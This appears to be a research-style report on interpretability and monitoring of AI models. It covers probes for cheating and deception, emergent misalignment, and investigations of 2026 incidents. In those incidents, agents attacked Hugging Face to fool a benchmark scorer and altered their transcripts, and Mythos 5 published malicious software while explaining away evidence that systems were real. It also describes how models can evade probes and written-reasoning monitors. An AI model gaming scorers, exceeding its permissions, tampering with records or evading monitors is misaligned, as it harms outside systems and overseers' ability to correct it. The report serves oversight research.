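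A model that can control its reasoning doesn't necessarily use that ability to hide anything. But Astra wrote less in one evaluation when told that someone was monitoring its reasoning, and some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. OpenAI said Astra could not yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, Reuters).

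In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring even better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He adds that monitors with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Lindsey reported a different change in Claude Mythos 5.2, a greater ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. A model like that could leave out its reasoning because it doesn't need to write it down, without intending to conceal it.

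In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how models become better at reasoning without writing and at controlling what they write. They found that models that predict text better, or that have certain changes to their architecture, reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. They call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. Developers can't easily avoid the problem by giving up better prediction and reinforcement learning, because both are ordinary ways of improving a model.

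In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. Astra may have behaved better. But if the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, the monitor may have missed more problems, and the number of flags alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Activation monitors don't need the model to write anything down, which explains much of the new interest in them. Lindsey says that the decline makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy such monitors, and OpenAI said in the Astra system card that it was investigating them. Neither statement means that they can already detect a model working against its developer. Developers trained the probes for Gemini and Claude on large collections of harmful requests. Real examples of a model working against its developer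 are far rarer, so researchers have to stage them, and a probe might then learn to recognise the staging instead of the behaviour.

### Probes for cheating

Reward hacking is a more promising case because examples are plentiful. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score through a shortcut its developer did not want, such as copying an answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a remembered solution, so these rates cover much milder conduct than the attack on Hugging Face.

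Goodfire's researchers found a direction for reward hacking by subtracting average activations on simple, invented code examples. Among the internet passages that activated it most strongly, one was about computer makers who design machines to do well on a speed test, and another was about a program that hid information to cheat at a task with aerial photographs. Neither resembles the training examples, so the direction seems to track something more general than bad code. But the strongest examples can make a label look more accurate than it is, as the section on explanations showed, and they don't establish that the model "knows" what it is doing in the sense of the title.

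Goodfire says its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a monitor reading the chain of thought misses. The second claim is directly relevant to the decline in written reasoning, but it is fairly easy to satisfy, since any two imperfect monitors will each catch some cases the other misses. A developer deciding whether to buy or build such a probe would want to know how many more cases it catches for the same number of false alarms.

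A probe's flags are more reliable when cheating is common. If half of all attempts involve cheating, and a probe catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, about 90% of its flags are correct. If the developer fixes the tasks and cheating falls to 1% of attempts, only about 8% of the same probe's flags are correct.

Goodfire proposes pausing training when a probe detects cheating, or using the probe's flags to find and repair broken tasks. Neither involves training the model to avoid the flags. OpenAI reports in *How we measure alignment* that it tracks misalignment flags during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. A better probe could therefore inform a decision the company already makes, which is easier than persuading a company to introduce a new one.

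Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these results. OpenAI has also discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Zvi reports that, under the agreement on outside assessors, Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform inside OpenAI, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. That should test the tools on important models, but a comparison by someone who doesn't sell them would be more persuasive.

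### Whether a probe counts as a success

A company can use a probe to identify requests that are probably harmful without learning how the model processes them. People may disagree about whether this is a success for interpretability, depending on what they think the field is for.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving safety problems directly and measuring progress empirically. By that standard, the Gemini probes succeeded. They also depend on the finding that harmful intent can often be read from a model's activations with very simple arithmetic. Engineers didn't have to know in advance that this would work.

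The objection to probes is that interpretability was supposed to explain models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls linear probes "the dumbest possible technique" and describes researchers turning to a mixture of methods after giving up hope of a single method that would amount to understanding. A probe can be improved without learning anything about the model. Google DeepMind's researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The search closed about half the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best possible probe. Late in the search, the best programs contained comments about "Holographic Attention" that the researchers found hard to understand.

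The first answer seems right for blocking harmful requests. A company that wants to stop people from getting help with a cyberattack needs accurate flags at a low cost, and an explanation of each flag would rarely change what it does. But the success of these probes is weak evidence for more ambitious interpretability, because the probes require so little of it. Probes are also less sufficient for monitoring the model's own conduct. If a probe flags a coding agent for cheating, its score doesn't distinguish between an impossible task, unclear instructions and training that rewarded the shortcut, so the developer still has to find the cause.

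## Using interpretability to correct a model

Interpretability can help engineers find the cause of a fault, choose a remedy, or apply the remedy by editing the model's internals directly. A method that helps with one of these may not help with the others. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, researchers used descriptions of its activations to find training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. These examples explained the fault, but the obvious remedy is to fix or delete them, which doesn't require editing the model's internals directly.

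### Locating a fact and editing it

It seems natural that an engineer who knows where a model stores a fact will also know where to change it. Meng and colleagues, whose editing method the first section described, chose which layers to edit with a technique called causal tracing. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" 92.3% of the time. If researchers add random noise to the words "Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.1%. They then run the noisy prompt again, restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

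$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the probability rises to 46%, the effect is about 0.5, which suggests that those layers carry much of the information about the fact.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where the tracing effect is largest. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, then used Meng's method to replace each fact with a false one, trying several layers separately. The tracing results were almost useless for predicting which edits would succeed. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At the layer that Meng's method normally edits, edits were slightly less successful for the facts that tracing located there.

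One reason is that the edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, about 59% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

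Hase and colleagues suggest that a model gathers information about a fact over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing still helped researchers understand how models recall facts and which word of the prompt matters most, but those are different questions from which layer to edit.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) partly defends localisation. It distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact from the parts that turn the fact into an answer of the required form. Editing the parts that form the answer may stop the model from giving it in one format but leave the fact available in another. Edits to the parts that look up the fact were more robust. This matters for removing dangerous knowledge, because an attacker can ask again in a different way. So the location of an edit can affect how thoroughly it works, even if edits in many places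 change the immediate answer.

Features present a similar problem. In another post in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that both seemed to mean "green" and were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature turned out to be about numerical colour codes, and suppressing it made the model give the code for blue when someone asked for green.

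In a small test, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked similar-looking features by how likely each was to change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it was given only the texts that most activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it influences. Engineers who want to correct a fault by steering therefore still have to try the candidate features one by one.

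### Bad advice and misaligned personas

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They produced the same effect with about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

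The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most on a set of test questions, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The most important one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others were active on sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions made them less misaligned.

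Their explanation is that the model learned many kinds of character from its original training text. A character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens that character, including its other bad habits.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts persona directions before any misaligned training, because a direction found in a misaligned model might only describe the result of that training. It also compares them with random directions as a control. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigates where such personas come from. In four open models, steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones nearly to normal. A search of a million web documents for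 text related to these features found recurring stories about villains and domination. These stories are a plausible origin, but finding them doesn't show that removing them would prevent the problem, and removing all of them from the training data would be impractical.

### Whether the repair needed the features

To repair the model trained on insecure code, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it a little more on correct answers. After 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. When they used 120 examples of correct health advice instead, the score was 0.5%.

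The researchers did not use the features for the repair, even to pick the 120 examples. Anyone who knew that bad code had caused the problem could have tried good code. The persona explanation does make the result less surprising, because a small amount of training might weaken a character as easily as it strengthened one. But the finding was not actionable for this repair by the first section's definition. Subtracting the toxic persona direction did use the model's internals, but the researchers accepted up to 10% incoherent answers with that remedy.

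The repair was also incomplete. On a broader set of tests, some misbehaviour was still above its original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that correct data from another subject mainly stops the original fault from spreading and does less to remove it.

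The features look more useful as a warning. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment tests still detected no misalignment. They began to detect it at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

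The result for the cheating model is the stronger evidence, because that model had a fault the main test missed. When 5% of the data was bad, the feature may only have revealed the contamination. That is still worth knowing, but a developer could also have a language model check all 6,000 examples for errors, and 300 bad ones should not be very hard to notice unless the errors are subtle.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and the fine-tuning was brief. They repeated the first step of their search using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the 100 whose activity increased most. An auditor who did not know what to look for would still have to pick these four out of the 100.

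### Persona vectors

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced a simpler tool for this kind of problem, called persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of a trait, such as flattery. An automatic procedure produces responses with and without the trait, and the persona vector $v$ is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets, the same calculation as in AxBench. Engineers can monitor how strongly the model's activations align with $v$, or subtract $v$ from them while the model runs to suppress the trait.

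They could also use $v$ to screen training data, by measuring each example's activations along $v$ and removing the highest-scoring examples. Suppose 1,000 examples in a set of 100,000 would teach the model to flatter, and the highest-scoring 5% contain 800 of them. Removing that 5% would also discard 4,200 good examples, and would cut the share of bad ones from 1% to about 0.2%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the bad examples a language model would catch by reading the data.

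In preventative steering, engineers add the vector for an unwanted trait, such as flattery, to the model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Fine-tuning on examples that contain flattery would normally change the weights to produce more activity along that vector. Steering already supplies that activity, so the weights change less.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested persona steering on Llama and Qwen models. Fine-tuning on data that showed a trait, without steering, raised the rate at which models displayed it from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering, which is applied during fine-tuning, only partly reduced the trait but left answers as coherent as before. Steering the original models while they ran brought the trait below 6% and usually kept coherence above 89%, but coherence fell to 40% in a hallucination test on Llama. The two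 methods are hard to compare because they were applied to different starting models.

The safety side effects were mostly good, apparently because the persona vectors overlapped with the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. The test of sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) on Llama was an exception. Each result comes from a single run, so the individual figures may not replicate, but the overlap is a reason to run several safety tests after steering against any trait.

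*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that persona vectors can adjust any trait independently. Two traits that engineers can steer separately may interfere when steered together, and the standard procedure can't extract a vector for some traits at all. The paper leaves open whether the vectors keep their meaning after fine-tuning, which matters for using them during training.

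### What researchers choose when any method is allowed

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* gives a broader view of which remedies work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of fault, including deception and sycophancy, in open models of 2–7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They could propose almost any training method, whether or not it used the model's internals, but could not copy answers from a stronger model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

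For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56% relied mainly on fine-tuning with example answers and 28% on training the model to prefer one answer to another. About a quarter added activation steering. The agents tended to follow whatever method was most common in the research literature on each fault, so these figures don't show which methods work.

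The best method for sycophancy did use internals. It steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy to make a "teacher", then trained the model to match the teacher's predictions. The finished model runs without steering. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with fewer methods allowed, which gives a rough idea of how much the internals contributed. Each score below is the share of the gap between the original model and perfect performance that the best method closed, averaged so that a method had to improve every benchmark.

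| Methods the agents could use against sycophancy | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4% |

Most of the improvement came from matching a copy. Steering the copy probably accounts for much of the last 7.7 points, but the agents in the final row could also use other methods. Each row comes from a single search on one small model.

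The best method for deception fine-tuned the model, without reading or steering activations, on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The agent restricted the changes to the attention layers because earlier interpretability research had located factual recall in other layers. The agent gave this reason before training, so there is no evidence that the restriction helped.

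Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers. The best human idea for reducing deception started from an experiment on a model's internals, in which copying activations from plain prompts into prompts that pressured the model to lie had raised its resistance from 49% to 86%. This suggested that the model still had the right answer under pressure, so the researcher proposed using ordinary fine-tuning to train it to answer as it would without pressure.

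According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison is weak evidence about which group is better at research, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of many attempts.

The test most relevant to a company used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 could only create training data for it, without using the model's internals. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that raised the model's alignment score in automated audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that uses fine-tuning to reduce faults such as sycophancy and political bias.

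All these faults were already known and measurable. An agent can't improve a score for a fault that nobody has noticed, so these studies are better evidence that fixing a fault doesn't require using a model's internals than that finding one doesn't.

### Training against an internal signal

If a probe can detect a fault, engineers could train the model to lower the probe's score $S$ while it learns its ordinary task:

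$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda S$$

The model can reduce $S$ by giving up the behaviour or by representing it in a way that the probe doesn't detect, and the penalty favours both equally.

In an invented example, a model's activation has two numbers, and the model cheats when their sum is above 1. A probe reads only the first, which was enough to detect cheating in the original model. On a difficult task the activation is [0.9, 0.3]. If cheating still earns a high score on the task, training may change the activation to [0, 1.2]. The probe's reading then drops to zero, but the model still cheats. Engineers could train a new probe to read the second number, but they would need new examples of cheating, which the old probe could no longer help them find.

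Behavioural measures have the same weakness. When Chen and colleagues scored their agents on only one benchmark for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page), the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third.

This is a reason to be careful about using internal signals in training, but not to rule it out. Some faults, such as a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested, may not show in its outputs, so an internal signal might be the only one available. The main safeguard is to keep other detectors out of training and use them only to check the result.

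Suppose engineers train 100 faulty models against a probe, and the training repairs 70 but leaves the other 30 faulty and able to evade the probe. All 100 pass the probe. If a second detector, kept out of training, catches 80% of the evasive models and never flags a repaired one, then 76 models pass both checks and six of those, or about 8%, are faulty. But if the second detector measures nearly the same direction in the models' activations as the first and catches only 20%, about 26% of the models that pass are faulty. The second detector therefore has to differ enough from the first to catch models that evade it, and a probe trained on the same examples may be too similar.

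Engineers can also put less optimisation pressure on the probe by using it to find bad training data or broken tasks, as Goodfire proposes, instead of penalising the activations directly. Some pressure remains if they do this repeatedly. A company that trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest probe score may be choosing the version that best evades the probe. Preventative steering and steered teachers need similar care, because low activity along a direction is weaker evidence that the trait has gone once engineers have used that direction in training.

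### Changes to released models

Orgad and colleagues write that alignment still relies on fine-tuning and data curation rather than interventions based on an understanding of the model. To show that an interpretability finding had changed a released model, a developer would have to document the finding, the change it led to, and why other evidence would not have led to the same change. The account of the language-switching fault in Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to meeting this standard, but the researchers did not report whether Anthropic corrected the faulty training examples. Google's probes changed what happens to some requests to Gemini, but they monitor the model without changing it.

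Finding the cause can also be harder than it was for Opus 4.6 or for GPT-4o, where the researchers had supplied the bad data themselves. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in its training for the models' misaligned behaviour. It found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, and it has some evidence that newer training environments were responsible. If so, Anthropic reduced the problem by changing the training without fully explaining its cause.

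## Investigations after safety incidents

Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI have attacked real outside systems while trying to complete an exercise in a cybersecurity test. When Anthropic looked for the cause of its models' misbehaviour, it could still run most of the tests it wanted on those models. The researchers who investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked mostly from written records.

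### The Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI investigated the breach itself and also invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an improvised message board. This was too much to read in six days, so the researchers left most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

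Investigators could still answer the main questions from the records. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI used the same kind of evidence on a larger scale, reviewing the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of training and test runs. It found that agents mostly discussed tasks that no model had ever solved. These were 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. Engineers can respond by fixing the tasks and the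 rewards.

The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research prototype, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype, and it moved the saved weights into restricted storage. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out experiments. METR's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second question is hard to answer without running the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover both questions, and that this could take weeks or months.

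The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's report. Henry may have read a different version of OpenAI's report, because he gives its length as 51 pages, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 37. His claim is consistent with the evidence that METR and OpenAI describe, which consists of text and records of actions. The absence of these words doesn't prove that nobody at OpenAI looked at activations, especially those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved, which remained in use. METR used it to analyse the transcripts.

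### What a running monitor would have caught

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made the claim in hindsight and gave no false-alarm rate, and METR's scope did not include checking it.

Someone also has to act on an alert. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the benchmark and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A probe would have helped little at that point, because the responders already knew roughly what the agents were doing.

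OpenAI now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity by default if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also extending chain-of-thought monitoring to all work in which a model can use tools, isolating its research systems more strictly, and setting thresholds for intervening in training. It based these decisions on the text and the security failures.

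### Anthropic changes its explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and it later found a fourth. An outside partner had built exercises in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they were using was simulated.

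In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It said it should not have relied only on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Its main concern was Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of the pieces. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the same model could recognise the evidence when it wasn't doing the task.

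The researchers also replayed the transcript from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without this evidence. When the output included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, the model always dropped its original plan, though in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

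Mythos 5 had explained away evidence about where it was, but Claude Opus 4.7 had failed to check whether it had permission. Opus 4.7 wrote that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate of any action against the company from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The researchers could tell the two models' faults apart by running the models, without reading any activations.

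### What the internal methods added

Anthropic then examined whether Mythos 5's activations matched what the model had written. It used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and a simpler method called the template lens, or T-lens, which averages the activations that come just before a particular word, such as "perhaps", in a large collection of text, then measures how closely a new activation resembles that average. Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was rationalising, or constructing an excuse to continue.

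| Signal in the activations | How often it appeared | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: doubt while calling the systems simulated (T-lens) | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| Mythos 5: "this is real" while calling the systems simulated (NLA) | 44 of 234 actions | none given |
| Mythos 5: rationalisation in answers to later questions (NLA) | 103 of 2,430 answers | none given |
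| Research model: rationalisation in answers to later questions (NLA) | 10 of 210 answers | no reliable signal when it chose to stop |

The T-lens result includes a comparison with matched text, which shows that the effect was small. If the matched text is a fair baseline, about seven in ten of the positions with signs of doubt would have had them anyway.

The second result is more striking but harder to interpret, because the NLA's verbaliser might have inferred for itself that the evidence was real. The verbaliser is a modified copy of the model, but it is not given the long transcript that had biased the original. Separate copies of Mythos 5 usually identified the evidence as real when given it alone. Applying the same NLA to an exercise that really was simulated would show how often it produces "this is real" by mistake.

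Anthropic offers an innocent explanation for the third result. The model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated and would probably have carried on afterwards, so "building a justification for continuing" could just describe the text. The comparison in the last row helps to address this problem, but it may include few answers. The research model said in 225 answers that it would not attack a real target, but continued with its task in 210 of them. If the comparison used only the other 15, there would be a 48% chance of seeing no signal even if rationalisation were equally common in both groups.

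Anthropic says the Mythos 5 results are inconclusive on their own and weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It trusts the chain of thought and the answers to later questions more, because researchers have more experience with them. It cites interpretability among the methods behind its revised explanation, but the replays and the test with separate copies already supported that explanation.

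Anthropic based its subsequent decisions on behavioural evidence. It added the scenarios to its pre-release tests, introduced monitors that can block dangerous actions, and set stricter requirements for outside partners. It also now considers it a mistake to have trained Mythos 5 without some tasks that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. It had left them out partly because employees found the resulting version more usable. After the incidents, it took a checkpoint from midway through training and trained it with a wider range of such tasks. That version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

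Anthropic published this work before outsiders had examined it. METR had agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to further transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check Anthropic's interpretation of the text. Checking the NLA results would also require the model's weights, which are needed to compute the activations.

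On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error can't be the cause. Anthropic reproduced some of the behaviour in simulations but left the incident out of its September assessment, saying it planned to assess those transcripts too.

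### What an investigator needs

Companies can't routinely save every activation in case something goes wrong. Suppose a model has 100 layers and computes 10,000 two-byte numbers at each layer for every token. Saving them all would take 2 megabytes per token, or 20 terabytes for a run of 10 million tokens. Investigators can instead run the saved text through the same weights again, which recreates the activations almost exactly.

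To study a model's internals after an incident, investigators need the exact version involved and permission to run it. A later version may behave differently, as Mythos 5.1 did in Anthropic's replays. OpenAI has kept the weights of its research prototype, so it could still study that model's internals if it let someone run the model in a secure setting.

The transcript also has to contain everything the model read, in order. This is harder for long runs, because the system periodically compresses earlier parts of the conversation to make room. After the second compression in the Mythos 5 transcript, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm to real systems rose from near zero to about 40%. An investigator who used the full conversation instead of the compressed one would be studying the model on different input from what it read during the run.

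Gaps in the record are a bigger problem for this kind of work than the tampering METR found. Agents had altered some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small tests. METR says the agents' technique did not let them see any output that was missing from the transcript. The altered transcripts therefore still contained what the model had read, so investigators could recompute the activations. But many transcripts lacked a small part of the activity, and investigators can't recompute activations for missing text.

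Finally, the tools have to work on long runs. Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the Mythos 5 transcript has 1,881 actions. Attribution graphs can cover only a few short passages, so researchers would first have to know which passages mattered. NLAs can cover more text, but researchers have to train one for each model. Probes can cover a whole transcript, but when Anthropic ran its cyber probes on the three main transcripts, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each. The probes are meant to detect offensive hacking, which the models had been asked to do, and they flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet. An investigator therefore could not use them to find when a model had begun to exceed its task.

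### Not needed or not ready

Deciding what to do after the Hugging Face breach probably did not require interpretability. The agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds, OpenAI could see which tasks had provoked it, and the company had to close the same security gaps whatever the activations contained. Henry objects that the investigators relied on the agents' own account, and that the agents were trying to edit the record. That is a fair concern about transcripts in general, but METR found that these agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and showed little interest in disguising their chain of thought.

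Henry also accepts that the tools are still at an early stage. He quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as saying that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The Mythos 5 investigation supports this view better than the Hugging Face inquiry, where nobody could try the tools on the main model. Anthropic had the weights and the transcript, but its interpretability methods gave only a weak answer to a question that the transcript could not settle.

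A better answer would have helped with monitoring. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning and actions after the event, on the Mythos 5 transcript. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning is not a general solution. In the research model's incident, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had written about the harm it caused, and it flagged nothing when given only the actions.

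A probe that detected when a model was treating a system as real, regardless of what the model wrote, could help with both cases. Anthropic's evidence isn't strong enough to show that such a signal exists in Mythos 5. The four incidents also consist of only seven runs, by four models, so Anthropic would have to stage more examples, and a model that concluded those were simulated would be correct.

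## Release decisions and claims that a model is safe

Before a release, nobody knows whether a model has a serious hidden fault, whereas people who investigate an incident already know that something went wrong. If a pre-release audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed something.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Auditors need only one confirmed example to show that a model has a fault, such as secretly sabotaging code, even if their tools miss many other faults. To show that the model doesn't have that fault, they need to know how often their tools would find it if it were there.

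Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and tests it with a tool that never gives a false alarm. If the prior chance is $p$ and the tool catches a share $d$ of hidden objectives, the chance that remains after a clean result is

$$P(\text{hidden objective}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

Among 1,000 such models, 100 would have a hidden objective. A tool that catches 95% of them would miss five and give 905 models a clean result, so a model with a clean result would have a 0.55% chance of having a hidden objective. With a tool that catches half, the chance would be 50 in 950, or 5.3%. A tool that catches none would leave the chance at 10%, but the developer would see the same clean result with all three tools.

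Running the test again adds little assurance if the tool may be unable to detect hidden objectives. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model has a hidden objective at 10%, and thinks it equally likely that the tool catches 95% of hidden objectives and that it catches none. One clean result lowers the chance to 5.5%. Further clean results can't lower it below about 5.3%, because a tool that catches nothing would produce them too.

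The developer therefore has to measure the detection rate on many known cases. To support a claim that the rate is at least 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level, a tool would have to catch 59 genuine cases without a miss, because a tool that catches 95% of cases has about a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row.

Researchers can measure detection rates on faults they have planted. In Anthropic's version of the auditing game, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts. If a 12% rate held for real hidden objectives, one attempt that found nothing would lower the estimated chance that a model has such an objective from 10% to 8.9%. But a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training, so nobody knows whether the rate would hold.

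### Probes for deception

A detector for deception would be especially useful before a release, because a deceptive model could pass every behavioural test. In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published work on probes for this purpose. Earlier researchers had mostly trained probes on true and false statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) explains that the Apollo researchers instead used pairs of instructions to train probes to detect an intention to lie.

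Later work that compared black-box monitors with and without these probes confirmed that the probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play, so they may partly be detecting the difference between factual and imaginative writing. Auditors could tolerate some of these false alarms because they can read the flagged transcripts. A bigger problem is that such a probe might miss a lie in a dry technical report. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* favours probes for particular types of deception, but a clean result would then cover only the types someone has thought of.

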